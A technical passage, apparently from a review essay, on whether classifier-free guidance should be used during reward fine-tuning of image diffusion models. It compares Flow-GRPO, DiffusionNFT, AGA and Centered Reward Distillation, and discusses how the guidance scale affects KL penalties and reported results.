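A direct check is to log the penalty before the first weight update. The tuned model and the base model are still identical at that point, so the penalty should be zero apart from rounding. If the tuned model had guidance on and the reference had it off, the penalty would start at

$$\frac{k_t^2\,\Delta t}{2\,\sigma_t^2}\,(w-1)^2\,\lVert v_c - v_\varnothing\rVert^2.$$

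At $w = 4.5$, the factor $(w-1)^2$ is 12.25. Since no tuning has happened yet, a penalty that starts well above zero is measuring guidance. The repository's ratio test would not catch this error because the reference does not appear in the likelihood ratio.

### Guidance-distilled models

FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, is a guidance-distilled model. It learned to reproduce guided output in one network pass, and it takes the guidance scale as an input alongside the prompt and the noise level. With $g$ for that input, an ideal distilled network computes

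$$f(x_t, t, c, g) = v_\varnothing + g\,(v_c - v_\varnothing).$$

The network's output includes guidance even though the software does not run the network again with an empty prompt. A developer may reasonably say that such training used "no guidance" because there is no second pass. For example, when a FLUX trainer from FastVideo (2025) computes the log-probability of a step, it sets the guidance input to 3.5 and uses the network's single prediction directly in the likelihood calculation, so the resulting likelihoods include the effect of guidance.

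The trainer appears to belong to DanceGRPO, which Zeyue Xue, Jie Wu and colleagues published in 2025, around the same time as Flow-GRPO. Both methods add noise to a flow sampler so that each step has a probability.

It is also possible to run a second pass on a distilled model and extrapolate again. For an empty prompt, the ideal network returns $v_\varnothing$ whatever the value of $g$, because the two predictions in its formula are then the same. Extrapolating from that output with an outer scale $w$ gives

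$$v_\varnothing + w\,g\,(v_c - v_\varnothing),$$

so the two scales multiply. An outer scale of 4 on top of a guidance input of 3.5 gives an effective scale of 14. Setting the outer scale to 1 still leaves 3.5.

verl-omni has separate settings for these two scales. Its guide to the method of Liu and colleagues describes `true_cfg_scale` as the ordinary guidance scale during sampling, which Qwen-Image uses. The other setting, `guidance_scale`, is for models with a guidance input, and users can leave it empty to disable it. For Qwen-Image, setting `true_cfg_scale` to 1 turns guidance off. For FLUX.1-dev, that alone would change nothing about the guidance in the weights. Setting the guidance input to 1 would ask the network for something like a conditional prediction, but the result would be reliable only if the distillation had covered that value. "Without guidance" could therefore mean either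 setting, and the resulting images could be very different.

The penalty also has a different scale on a distilled model. With ordinary guidance at 3.5, the software multiplies the change in the conditional output by 3.5 before squaring it. A distilled network outputs the guided prediction directly, so the change in its output is squared without being multiplied first. If a weight update changes each network's conditional output by the same amount and leaves the unconditional output unchanged, the ordinary guided penalty is 3.5², or 12.25, times as large as the distilled one. A penalty coefficient from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium may therefore be a poor starting point for FLUX.1-dev, even if both papers report a guidance scale of 3.5.

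Penalising a distilled model takes less compute, because the guided comparison needs two network passes instead of four. However, one comparison gives only a single shift and doesn't show how much of it came from the conditional side. Repeating the comparison with other guidance inputs would help, but the ideal formula assumes the network is linear in $g$, which may not hold after tuning.

### What the training frameworks specify

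Ping and colleagues built Flow-Factory to let developers combine different models, training methods and rewards through configuration files. They tested it on FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO and two methods that do not need step probabilities, DiffusionNFT and Advantage Weighted Matching. With PickScore as the reward, all three runs matched the reward gains of the original implementations in a similar number of steps. The paper does not state the guidance input for any run. Matching reward curves are good evidence that the training code works, but they provide little evidence that the divergence figures match, because models with very different drift can reach the same reward.

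verl-omni's documentation is more specific about sampling. By default, the framework copies the sampling settings into the configuration for the model it trains, so the likelihood calculation should receive the same guidance scale. The penalty is optional, and verl-omni suggests a coefficient of 0.001 for its Qwen-Image example. For runs with LoRA, a comment in verl-omni's source code for the diffusion trainer explains that the reference is the trained model without the LoRA weights. That settles which weights the reference uses but not its guidance scale, which the documentation does not give either.

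Hardware limits can also determine whether guidance stays on. verl-omni's full-weight example for Qwen-Image trains without guidance on four Nvidia H200 processors, and according to the guide to Flow-GRPO, turning guidance on requires more GPU resources. A published figure at $w = 1$ may therefore reflect available memory as much as a view about which divergence to penalise.

| Pipeline | Sampling | Likelihood ratio | Penalty | Evaluation |
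|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, PyTorch version | Commonly 5.0 | Same as sampling if the switch is on | No penalty | No separate setting |
| DPOK, derivation | $w \ge 1$, no value | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | $w \ge 1$, no value |
| Flow-GRPO, first version | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; base scores match about 4.5 |
| FastVideo's FLUX trainer, probably DanceGRPO's | – | Guidance input 3.5, one pass | – | – |
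| Flow-Factory, FLUX.1-dev runs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| verl-omni, general settings | User sets it | Copied from sampling by default | Optional; scale not stated | Not stated |
| verl-omni, full-weight Qwen-Image | 1 | 1 | Optional; scale not stated | Not stated |

The dashes mark uses outside FastVideo's log-probability function. No row gives a number for the scale inside the penalty, so none of these descriptions is enough to reproduce a divergence figure. Some pipelines have no such figure. Wang, for example, trained without a KL penalty and relied on changes to the ratio and its clipping to limit reward hacking.

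### Flow-GRPO's experiment with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues compared training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without the penalty. The penalty coefficient was 0.04 for GenEval and 0.01 for PickScore.

The GenEval runs with and without the penalty both scored 0.95, so the penalty did not measurably reduce accuracy. It also prevented about 95% of the loss in image quality (4.01 with it and 2.77 without it, against 4.07 for the base model). The image quality scores come from DeQA, a model that rates how much distortion and damaged texture affect a picture's perceived quality. Many different sets of weights can probably reach 0.95 on GenEval, and the penalty favours those whose predictions stay close to the base model's.

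With PickScore as the reward, the run without the penalty lost variety instead of quality. DeQA would not detect this failure, because it scores distortion within each image and a model can produce the same clean image repeatedly. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent the collapse, which is somewhat surprising because the endpoint KL penalises lost variety only lightly. One possible explanation is that Flow-GRPO penalises changes along the whole sampling path, which can add up to far more than the change in the finished images.

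These results are good evidence that a penalty can prevent both kinds of damage. They do not reveal what guidance contributed, because the comparison changes the penalty and not the guidance scale. At $w = 4.5$, at least three different changes could have lowered the GenEval run's quality score to 2.77:

- The conditional prediction became worse, so pictures would look damaged even without guidance.
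- The unconditional prediction changed, and guidance multiplied the change by 3.5.
- Both predictions changed a little in different directions, and guidance turned the small differences into a large one.

If the base model and the tuned model ran at the same guidance scale, guidance alone can't explain the fall from 4.07 to 2.77. It may still have amplified a change that tuning caused.

A follow-up experiment that needs little compute would sample the base model and both GenEval models at several guidance scales, including $w = 1$, and score all the images with DeQA. It would compare each tuned model with the base model at the same scale, since the base model's unguided images are already poor. If the unpenalised model were much worse than the base model at $w = 4.5$ but no worse at $w = 1$, the damage would have come through guidance. If the difference were similar at both scales, a worse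 conditional prediction would be the more likely cause.

This test would separate the effects of guidance at sampling time, but not during training. That would take four training runs, one for each combination of guidance on or off and penalty on or off. The guidance scale changes the size of the penalty for the same weights, so it would be fairer to try several coefficients both with and without guidance, and compare models that reached the same reward, than to use 0.04 in both penalised runs. The clip range would need similar treatment.

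### What a paper needs to state

To compare divergence figures between papers, readers need the guidance scales used for both the tuned model and the reference in the penalty. If the model takes guidance as an input, they need that value as well as the outer scale. They also need the prompt used for the unconditional prediction, because some users replace the empty prompt with a description of things to avoid, which changes that prediction and therefore the guided one.

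The paper should also give the scale used to sample the noisy images and state whether those images came from the tuned model's sampling path or from adding noise to finished images. Two penalties with the same formula can differ because they average over different noisy images.

The sampler's noise settings also affect the measured KL. Flow-GRPO's noise strength changes with $t$, whereas Ping and colleagues list DanceGRPO's as constant. The following comparison uses illustrative values of $a = 0.7$ for Flow-GRPO and $\sigma_t = 0.3$ for DanceGRPO, with the same step length and difference in velocity. The constant schedule's per-step KL is about 32 times Flow-GRPO's near pure noise, at $t = 0.9$, and about 0.8 times Flow-GRPO's near the finished image, at $t = 0.1$. No single conversion factor would make the two papers' figures comparable, because the ratio depends on where in the path the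 models differ.

If a paper reports the KL penalty as a sum over steps, the total depends on how many steps are penalised. Liu and colleagues train on 10 denoising steps per iteration in their original method and on one or two in a faster version, where the other steps are deterministic. The sum in the faster version will usually be smaller, and it no longer bounds the endpoint KL, because changes to the deterministic steps alter the image without adding to the penalty.

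Finally, the paper should state whether it sums or averages the squared differences within each prediction. Modern generators usually work on a compressed version of the image, such as a 64-by-64 grid with 16 numbers at each point. A sum over that grid is 65,536 times as large as an average, a far bigger difference than guidance could plausibly cause.

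## The case for training without guidance

Developers who turn guidance off during reward tuning mostly do so to save effort and computing time. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for this in *DiffusionNFT*, whose tuning method keeps guidance off throughout. They object that guidance requires both a conditional and an unconditional model, so tuning a guided generator involves two models, which they call complicated and inefficient. In most generators the two "models" are one network run with two different prompts, but a guided update still has to account for both outputs.

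Zheng and colleagues also have a conceptual reason for training without guidance. They regard guidance as a fixed form of reward tuning, in which the conditional prediction stands for good examples, the unconditional prediction for bad ones, and the sampler moves away from the bad ones. If training can learn a similar push from actual rewards, the guidance carried over from pretraining may be unnecessary.

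Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, made the same recommendation in October 2025. In the section on training speed in the official code repository, they advise users to leave guidance off in both training and testing because, they say, reward tuning already distils guidance into the network. Their faster recipe also trains on only a few of the sampling steps and adds noise with a different sampler, Coefficients-Preserving Sampling. The published reward curves for GenEval and PickScore come from runs without guidance, but they do not show how much of the speedup came from removing it. The VeRL-Omni documentation gives the same advice.

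### How DiffusionNFT trains a single network

Flow-GRPO records the sampler's noisy steps and makes the successful ones more likely. DiffusionNFT needs only the finished images. A copy of the network called the old model generates a group of images for each prompt, using any sampler, and a scoring program rates them. The trainer then turns each score $r$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$q = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r-\bar r}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right).$$

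Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and $Z$ is a scaling constant, such as a standard deviation. An image with an average score gets $q = 0.5$, one scoring $Z/2$ above average gets 0.75, and one scoring $Z$ or more above average gets 1. The method treats $q$ as the probability that the image is a good example.

Next, the trainer mixes each finished image with fresh noise, as in ordinary flow matching. This gives a noisy image $x_t$ and a known velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$. The old model and the model in training both predict the velocity from the noisy image and the prompt. With $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ and $v_\theta$ for these two conditional predictions, the trainer computes

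$$v^+ = (1-b)\,v_{\mathrm{old}} + b\,v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+b)\,v_{\mathrm{old}} - b\,v_\theta.$$

The constant $b$ appears as $\beta$ in the original paper, but it is not the coefficient of a penalty towards the base model. The two velocities are mirror images, with the old prediction halfway between them. If $b = 1$, for example, $v^+$ is simply the new prediction. Zheng and colleagues call them the implicit positive and negative velocities, because they come from arithmetic on existing predictions and need no extra networks. The loss is

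$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\,q\,\lVert v^+ - v\rVert^2 + (1-q)\,\lVert v^- - v\rVert^2\,\big].$$

A good image pulls $v^+$ towards its velocity, while a bad image pulls $v^-$ towards its velocity, which pushes the new prediction the opposite way. Without this negative half, rewards collapsed almost immediately.

Expanding the squares makes the effect easier to see. For one noisy image, the loss equals

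$$b^2\lVert v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{old}}\rVert^2 \;-\; 2b\,(2q-1)\,(v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{old}})\cdot(v - v_{\mathrm{old}})$$

plus a term that does not depend on the new prediction. The second part moves the new prediction towards the velocities of above-average images and away from those of below-average images. An average image, with $q = 0.5$, contributes nothing to it. The first part keeps the new prediction close to the old one. (In practice, the trainer also rescales each squared error by the typical size of the error, which changes the weighting.)

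With unlimited data and model capacity, the best prediction is

$$v_\theta^\star = v_{\mathrm{old}} + \frac{2}{b}\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\,q\,(v - v_{\mathrm{old}}) \mid x_t, c\,\big],$$

provided that the old model correctly predicts the average velocity for its own images. This resembles the guidance formula, which one can write as $v_c + (w-1)(v_c - v_\varnothing)$. Both add a multiple of some direction to a starting prediction. A guided sampler works out its direction at every step with a second network evaluation. DiffusionNFT instead trains the network to output the sum, so a single conditional prediction is enough when making images, and the unconditional prediction never appears in the loss.

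After each round, the old model's weights move part of the way towards the new ones. Zheng and colleagues found that copying the new weights outright gave fast early progress but could end in collapse, while keeping 90% of the old weights each time made training too slow. By default, they start with nearly full copying and gradually raise the share of old weights to one half.

### A penalty towards the old model only

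DiffusionNFT as published has no penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. It uses the pretrained weights only to initialise the old model and the model in training. The term $b^2\lVert v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{old}}\rVert^2$ penalises changes in the conditional prediction relative to the old model, which is itself updated to follow the model in training.

Zhu (2026), in *A KL-Regularized Reward-Tilting View of DiffusionNFT*, works out what this means for the finished images. If the old model stayed fixed, the best distribution would be

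$$p^\star(x) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{old}}(x)\,\exp(2q/b),$$

which is the solution of a KL-penalised problem with $q$ as the reward and $b/2$ as the coefficient. At $b = 1$, an image with $q = 1$ gains a factor of about 7.4 in its odds against an image with $q = 0$. If the old model moves to the new optimum after every round, the exponents add up. Five rounds would multiply the odds by about 22,000.

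Real training is slower than this calculation suggests. The calculation assumes that every round reaches its optimum and that an image keeps the same $q$ throughout, whereas DiffusionNFT scores images relative to a group that improves during training. But nothing in the loss pulls the model back towards the pretrained one. Zhu shows that adding a KL penalty towards the pretrained model, with coefficient $\beta$, changes the final distribution to the pretrained one multiplied by $\exp(q/\beta)$. In that idealised setting, the penalty towards the old model affects only the path training takes to the final distribution.

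Some implementations offer such an anchor. VeRL-Omni's *DiffusionNFT* (2026), a guide to using the method in that framework, lists an optional penalty on the squared difference between the trained model's prediction and the reference model's. In a guidance-free run, both predictions would be conditional. Two runs described as "DiffusionNFT" may therefore differ in whether they use a penalty to keep the trained model near the base model.

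Zheng and colleagues also claim an advantage they call forward consistency. DiffusionNFT trains on images with fresh noise added, as pretraining does, so they expect the tuned network to remain a proper denoiser of its own images. That would help preserve the match between noisy and deterministic samplers, which a policy-gradient update can break. But the optimum is only approximately forward consistent. At each noise level, it multiplies the old density by the exponential of the expected $2q/b$, whereas reweighting the finished images and then adding noise would multiply it by the expected exponential, which is generally larger. Bradley and Nakkiran describe the same kind of mismatch for guidance. The mismatch shrinks when each update is small, so it is reasonable to expect forward consistency from cautious training, though it isn't guaranteed.

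### What DiffusionNFT achieved

Zheng and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 512 by 512 resolution. In the most cited experiment, DiffusionNFT raised the model's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO with guidance reached 0.95 after more than 5,000.

The base model's starting score is 0.24 without guidance, compared with the usual 0.63 with guidance. The table compares the base model with several tuned versions, and higher is better in every column. ImageReward is another learned model of human preference.

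| Model | Guidance when sampling | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Off | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | −0.58 |
| Base model | On | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO's released GenEval model | On | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 1.06 |
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval reward, unguided start | Off | 0.97 | 0.30 | 21.78 | 0.74 |
| DiffusionNFT, GenEval reward | Off | 0.98 | 0.36 | 21.92 | 0.68 |
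| DiffusionNFT, five rewards | Off | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 1.49 |

A model can start from 0.24 and still improve, because these methods need only some good images in each group. If every image had a 24% chance of success, a group of 24 would contain no success about once in 700 groups. Real prompts vary in difficulty, and an unguided model may almost never succeed on the hardest ones. The poor start did affect the five-reward run, where Zheng and colleagues spent the first 800 iterations on learned rewards such as PickScore to improve image quality before introducing GenEval and text rendering.

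DiffusionNFT's model tuned only on GenEval improved on the unguided base model on every measure, but stayed below the guided base model on every measure except GenEval. When tuned with five rewards, the model beat both the guided base model and the much larger FLUX.1-dev on all four measures, including ImageReward, which it was not trained on. An unguided model can evidently outperform a guided one if the rewards cover enough of what guidance was improving.

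### What else differed from Flow-GRPO

The comparison of 1,000 steps with more than 5,000 is not a test of guidance. The two methods shared the number of images per prompt, the size of the LoRA update and the learning rate. But DiffusionNFT also used:

- a loss on noised finished images instead of likelihood ratios for sampling steps;
- a deterministic second-order sampler instead of a noisy first-order one;
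- a slowly updated old model to collect the images;
- a different weighting across noise levels;
- no penalty towards the pretrained model.

Several of these choices affected the results when Zheng and colleagues varied them one at a time. Deterministic samplers gave better results than noisy ones, especially with PickScore as the reward. Giving more weight to nearly finished images made training collapse. None of these tests used DiffusionNFT with guidance on.

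The paper's appendix has a better comparison, in which both methods started from the unguided base model. Flow-GRPO reached 0.97 on GenEval after 4,000 steps, and DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 after 1,000. So Flow-GRPO doesn't need guidance to do well on GenEval either, and DiffusionNFT still took about a quarter as many steps when neither method used guidance.

Turning guidance off halves the network evaluations per sampling step, which by itself can save at most about half the computing time of an iteration. Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in wall-clock time, depending on the task. Removing guidance could explain more than about a twofold speedup only if it also reduced the number of iterations needed. The Flow-GRPO scores suggest there may be a modest reduction, though the released model and the unguided rerun may have differed in other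 settings, such as the divergence penalty.

### The argument from the divergence penalty

Another argument for turning guidance off concerns what the penalty measures. If training and inference both use $w = 1$, the penalty applies to the same prediction that generates the images. A change in the unconditional prediction can't offset a change in the conditional one in the penalty, and the penalty coefficient doesn't need adjusting for the guidance scale. For an ideal base model, the reference is also the same whether or not the sampler adds noise.

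This looks like a better reason than saving time, but Zheng and colleagues instead cite complexity and efficiency, and Liu and colleagues cite speed. DiffusionNFT as published could hardly rely on the argument, because it has no penalty for diverging from the pretrained model. The algebra is sound, but neither group tested whether an unguided penalty prevents reward hacking better than a guided one.

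Cao and colleagues note that a penalty computed without guidance does not constrain the combination of predictions that a guided sampler uses. This matters only if people run the tuned model with guidance.

### The weak reference

Even if everyone samples at $w = 1$, a penalty towards the unguided base model has a serious drawback, because that model makes poor images. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* that strongly anchoring a model to its unguided base can pull it towards low-quality images and work against the reward.

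The harm is likely to be greatest in qualities the reward does not measure. With a KL penalty, the ideal tuned model is the reference reweighted by reward, so two images with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference. Among images that pass GenEval's checks, for example, convincing lighting and sensible backgrounds would be only as common as they were under the reference. An unguided reference therefore preserves the weaknesses of a model that scored 20.51 on PickScore without guidance and 22.34 with it.

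Suppose training improved the conditional prediction until it exactly matched the base model's guided prediction at $w = 4.5$. The conditional prediction would shift by $3.5\,(v_c - v_\varnothing)$, and an unguided penalty would be proportional to $12.25\,\lVert v_c - v_\varnothing\rVert^2$. The penalty would count the whole change as drift, even though users of the base model get the same change by turning guidance on.

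Cao and colleagues derive an identity that expresses the same objection in terms of finished images. Let $\mu_1$ be the base model's distribution without guidance and $\mu_w$ its distribution with guidance. For any tuned distribution $p$ with suitable densities,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\mu_w) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\mu_1) - \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log\frac{\mu_w}{\mu_1}\right].$$

Switching from the unguided reference to the guided one therefore has the same effect as adding $\beta\log(\mu_w/\mu_1)$ to the reward. This term favours images that guidance makes more common, so a team that chooses the unguided reference must rely on its own reward to cover the same qualities. The equivalence holds for the endpoint KL, which penalties on velocity differences only approximate.

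The objection doesn't apply to DiffusionNFT by default, because it has no anchor, but this leaves its drift open-ended. The objection does apply to guidance-free Flow-GRPO with its KL penalty, and to DiffusionNFT with the optional anchor if that anchor is also unguided.

### Training without guidance but anchoring to a guided model

Zhu and colleagues reply to their own objection with a compromise. Their method, Centered Reward Distillation, samples and trains at $w = 1$ but uses the base model at $w = 4.5$ as the reference for its penalty. Apart from a coefficient, the penalty is

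$$\lVert v_{\theta,c} - v_{\mathrm{ref},4.5}\rVert^2,$$

where $v_{\theta,c}$ is the tuned model's conditional prediction and $v_{\mathrm{ref},4.5}$ is the frozen model's guided prediction. It starts at $12.25\,\lVert v_c - v_\varnothing\rVert^2$ before any tuning. In a pipeline meant to use the same guidance scale for both models, a starting value like that would indicate a bug, but here it is deliberate. With no reward at all, the penalty would simply train the network to reproduce guided output in one pass.

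The compromise keeps much of the appeal of guidance-free training. The penalty omits the tuned model's unconditional prediction, so that prediction can't cancel a change in the conditional one. The penalty also needs three network predictions per noisy image, one fewer than a fully guided comparison.

Zhu and colleagues also multiply the penalty coefficient by each image's raw reward, which ranges from 0 to 1. This lets the model change freely on failed images and keeps it close to the guided base model on successful ones. In separate tests, a larger coefficient slowed learning but generally gave better-looking images.

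The results support the compromise, with some caveats. On GenEval, Centered Reward Distillation scored 0.93 and DiffusionNFT, rerun by the same researchers, scored 0.92. The gap in ImageReward on unrelated prompts was larger, with 0.98 for Centered Reward Distillation and 0.63 for DiffusionNFT. When the reward was text rendering, Centered Reward Distillation was less accurate (0.92 against 0.97) but had a higher ImageReward (0.87 against −0.81). DiffusionNFT's ImageReward there was lower than Zheng and colleagues found for the unguided base model.

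The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guided anchor, because the two methods also use different reward losses and update their old models differently. Zhu and colleagues took the DiffusionNFT results from early checkpoints, where they saw less reward hacking. That choice probably made DiffusionNFT's image quality look better than it would have later in training and may have lowered its GenEval score.

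They also tested Advantage Weighted Matching, another method that trains on noised versions of finished images, with and without guidance. With the text-rendering reward, accuracy was almost the same (0.96 with guidance and 0.97 without), but ImageReward was 0.96 with guidance and −0.64 without. This comparison is closer to a direct test of guidance, and it counts against leaving guidance out when the reward is narrow. But it is unclear whether the guided version used guidance in training or only when sampling. If it was only when sampling, the result would be little evidence about how best to train.

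### When users switch guidance back on

A developer can tune and test a model at $w = 1$, but users may run it with their usual guidance setting. The sampler then also uses the unconditional prediction, which tuning may have changed in uncontrolled ways.

Zheng and colleagues turned guidance back on in one case. Training on text rendering alone had damaged their models' performance on other measures, so they computed those other scores with guidance. DiffusionNFT's text-rendering model then scored 21.63 on PickScore and 0.37 on ImageReward, below the guided base model's 22.34 and 0.85 but well above the 20.53 and −0.81 from Zhu and colleagues' rerun. The rerun was a separate training run, so the gap between its scores and those of Zheng and colleagues is only a rough indication of how much guidance helped.

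The figures for Centered Reward Distillation are better controlled, because Zhu and colleagues sampled the same tuned models at three guidance scales. In the table, "task score" means GenEval accuracy for the first model and text-rendering accuracy for the second.

| Training reward | Sampling scale | Task score | Aesthetics | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 1 | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 | 22.48 |
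| GenEval | 1.5 | 0.93 | 5.42 | 1.05 | 22.55 |
| GenEval | 3 | 0.92 | 5.37 | 1.10 | 22.43 |
| Text rendering | 1 | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 | 22.40 |
| Text rendering | 1.5 | 0.92 | 5.31 | 0.97 | 22.50 |
| Text rendering | 3 | 0.87 | 5.28 | 1.04 | 22.44 |

A little guidance raised both preference scores and left the task scores unchanged. At $w = 3$, text accuracy fell by five points and the aesthetics score dropped slightly, while ImageReward kept rising. These models still worked with guidance, but gained much less from it than the base model does.

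If the conditional prediction had fully absorbed the effect of guidance at a scale of 4.5 and the unconditional prediction had not changed, the two scales would multiply, and sampling at 3 would act like guidance at 13.5 on the base model. The small changes in the scores make that unlikely. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network had absorbed guidance only partly, though a change in the unconditional prediction could also have weakened the effect. Their tests stop at 3, so they don't show what happens at 4.5, the base model's standard setting.

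## The case for keeping guidance and matching the reference to it

If people will run the tuned model with guidance, the penalty should constrain the guided pictures directly, because an unguided penalty constrains them only partly. Keeping guidance on during training also lets the scoring program rate the kind of pictures users will see. Training then starts from pictures that are already good, whereas DiffusionNFT's five-reward run, which trained without guidance, had to improve general image quality first.

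Advantage-Gated Adaptation (AGA), by Cao and colleagues, uses the guided base model as the reference for its penalty. GuidanceNFT, by Liu and colleagues, also trains on guided images, but it mainly changes DiffusionNFT's reward update, which guided images can bias.

### A guided reference adds a reward

The identity that relates the guided and unguided references follows from the penalised objective. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_w$ again for the base model's unguided and guided distributions, the objective with the guided reference is

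$$J_w(p) = \mathbb{E}_p[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_p[\log p - \log \mu_w].$$

Adding and subtracting $\log \mu_1$ inside the second average, then regrouping, gives

$$J_w(p) = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[r + \beta\log\frac{\mu_w}{\mu_1}\right] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\mu_1).$$

Cao and colleagues call the extra term an implicit reward. The derivation requires only that both distributions have positive density wherever the tuned model produces pictures and that the averages are finite.

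Suppose guidance makes a particular picture 20 times as common. The guided reference then adds $\beta \ln 20$, about $3\beta$, to that picture's reward. With $\beta = 0.04$ this is 0.12, which is noticeable when rewards range from 0 to 1. Pictures that guidance makes rarer lose reward in the same way. Two teams that use the same scoring program and the same $\beta$ but different guidance scales in their references are therefore pursuing different goals. The guided reference can make up for qualities that the scoring program misses, but it also rewards any narrowing of style that guidance brings.

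Changing $\beta$ does not change how much this preference matters in the ideal result. The best tuned distribution is

$$p^\star \;\propto\; \mu_1\cdot\frac{\mu_w}{\mu_1}\cdot e^{r/\beta},$$

so the picture in the example gains a factor of 20 whatever $\beta$ is. A larger $\beta$ only weakens the effect of the proxy reward. A team that wants a weaker preference for guided-looking pictures would have to choose a reference with a lower $w$.

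*Diff-Instruct++* (Luo, 2024) introduced the idea of guidance as a reward. It studies generators that make an image in a single network pass and usually learn from an existing diffusion model. Luo proved that learning from a guided model is equivalent to learning from the unguided one with an added reward. That reward is the log ratio of an image's probability with the prompt to its probability without it, summed over noise levels. The matching guidance scale is $w = 1 + 1/\beta$, so $w = 4.5$ gives $\beta \approx 0.29$. Luo's result compares noisy images at every noise level, whereas the identity above compares finished ones.

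AGA penalises the squared difference between guided predictions on finished images with fresh noise added. Cao and colleagues caution that this penalty is not the endpoint KL, so the identity supports choosing the guided reference but does not describe what the training minimises. The difference can matter in practice. Passaro and colleagues combined a velocity penalty with a term that acts on the distribution of finished images. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this increased diversity by up to 29% over methods with only the velocity penalty, at the same reward.

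### How AGA treats good and bad images

The "anchors" in the title *When Anchors Shift the Target* are mostly predictions from a moving copy of the model being trained, such as DiffusionNFT's old model, rather than references for the divergence penalty. Many methods use these predictions to keep learning stable.

Adding noise to a finished image gives a known velocity $v$. Let $A$ be a weight that is positive if the image scored above average and negative if it scored below. The simplest loss is $\tfrac{A}{2}\lVert v_\theta - v\rVert^2$, whose gradient with respect to the prediction $v_\theta$ grows with the distance between $v_\theta$ and $v$. When $A$ is positive, training moves $v_\theta$ towards $v$ and the gradient shrinks, but when $A$ is negative, training moves $v_\theta$ away from $v$ and the gradient keeps growing, so training can diverge.

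The usual remedy adds $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{old}}\rVert^2$, where $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the moving copy's prediction. If $A + \gamma$ is positive, the loss for this image is lowest at

$$v_{\mathrm{old}} + \frac{A}{A+\gamma}\,(v - v_{\mathrm{old}}).$$

For a bad image with $A = -0.5$, $\gamma$ must be at least 0.5 to stop the push from growing. But for a good image with $A = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.5$ moves the target halfway back to the old prediction. Cao and colleagues call this conflict anchor coupling and prove that it affects every rule in which $\gamma$ is a constant plus a multiple of $A$. DiffusionNFT's rule is $\gamma = b - A$, which puts the target $A/b$ of the way from the old prediction to $v$. With $A = 0.5$, this is half the distance at $b = 1$ and five times the distance at $b = 0.1$.

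AGA uses $\gamma = 0$ for good images, which keeps their original targets, and $\gamma = -A$ for bad ones, so that each bad image gives a push that does not grow as the prediction moves away.

The proof considers one image at a time, but many finished images can lead to the same noisy one, and the network has to make a single prediction for all of them. If we average AGA's loss over good and bad images, the bad ones still make the best prediction depend on the moving copy, so AGA reduces the coupling but doesn't eliminate it.

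The ablations still support the rule. Cao and colleagues trained text-rendering models without guidance, changed only $\gamma$, and sampled the results at $w = 4.5$. Training collapsed without a moving copy. With $\gamma = -A$ for both good and bad images, accuracy rose for about 100 steps while image quality was already falling, so someone monitoring only the reward curve would not have noticed the problem early. That run ended with a text accuracy of 0.34 and an ImageReward of −1.74. DiffusionNFT's rule with $b = 0.1$ matched AGA's accuracy of 0.94, but its ImageReward was 0.67 compared with AGA's 0.83.

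### AGA with and without guidance

Full AGA uses $w = 4.5$ for training images, the penalty and evaluation. The reward term updates the conditional prediction, while the penalty applies to the guided one. Cao and colleagues also trained a version at $w = 1$, and the table compares the two. ImageReward and the last PickScore column come from DrawBench, a separate set of prompts for testing general image quality.

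| Training reward | Training scale | Evaluation scale | Task score | ImageReward | PickScore on DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 1 | – | −0.50 | 20.74 |
| None (base model) | – | 4.5 | – | 0.92 | 22.45 |
| GenEval | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 21.91 |
| GenEval | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 22.07 |
| Text rendering | 1 | 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 22.23 |
| Text rendering | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 22.16 |
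| PickScore | 1 | 1 | 23.52 | 1.29 | 23.89 |
| PickScore | 4.5 | 4.5 | 23.57 | 1.38 | 23.87 |

The GenEval result appears to support guidance strongly, but the comparison is confounded because the evaluation scale also changed and guidance at sampling time improves ImageReward by itself. With guidance, AGA raised GenEval accuracy from 0.63 to 0.96 without lowering the base model's ImageReward. Three guidance-free competitors scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on GenEval, with ImageReward between 0.48 and 0.75.

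Only the text-rendering rows use the same evaluation scale for both versions. In those rows, training with guidance improved accuracy by three points and slightly lowered both preference scores, though the guided figures come from step 200 and the unguided ones from step 300. These results give much weaker evidence for training with guidance than the GenEval rows seem to.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether guided training could replace an explicit preference reward. They compared guided training on text rendering alone with guidance-free training on text rendering plus PickScore, sampling both models at a guidance scale of 4.5. The guided model had better accuracy (0.97 against 0.94) and ImageReward (0.79 against 0.58). But the guidance-free model trained on text rendering alone had a still higher ImageReward, 0.83. Adding PickScore to guidance-free training evidently lowered ImageReward,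 so the guided model's advantage over the mixed-reward model is weak evidence for guidance.

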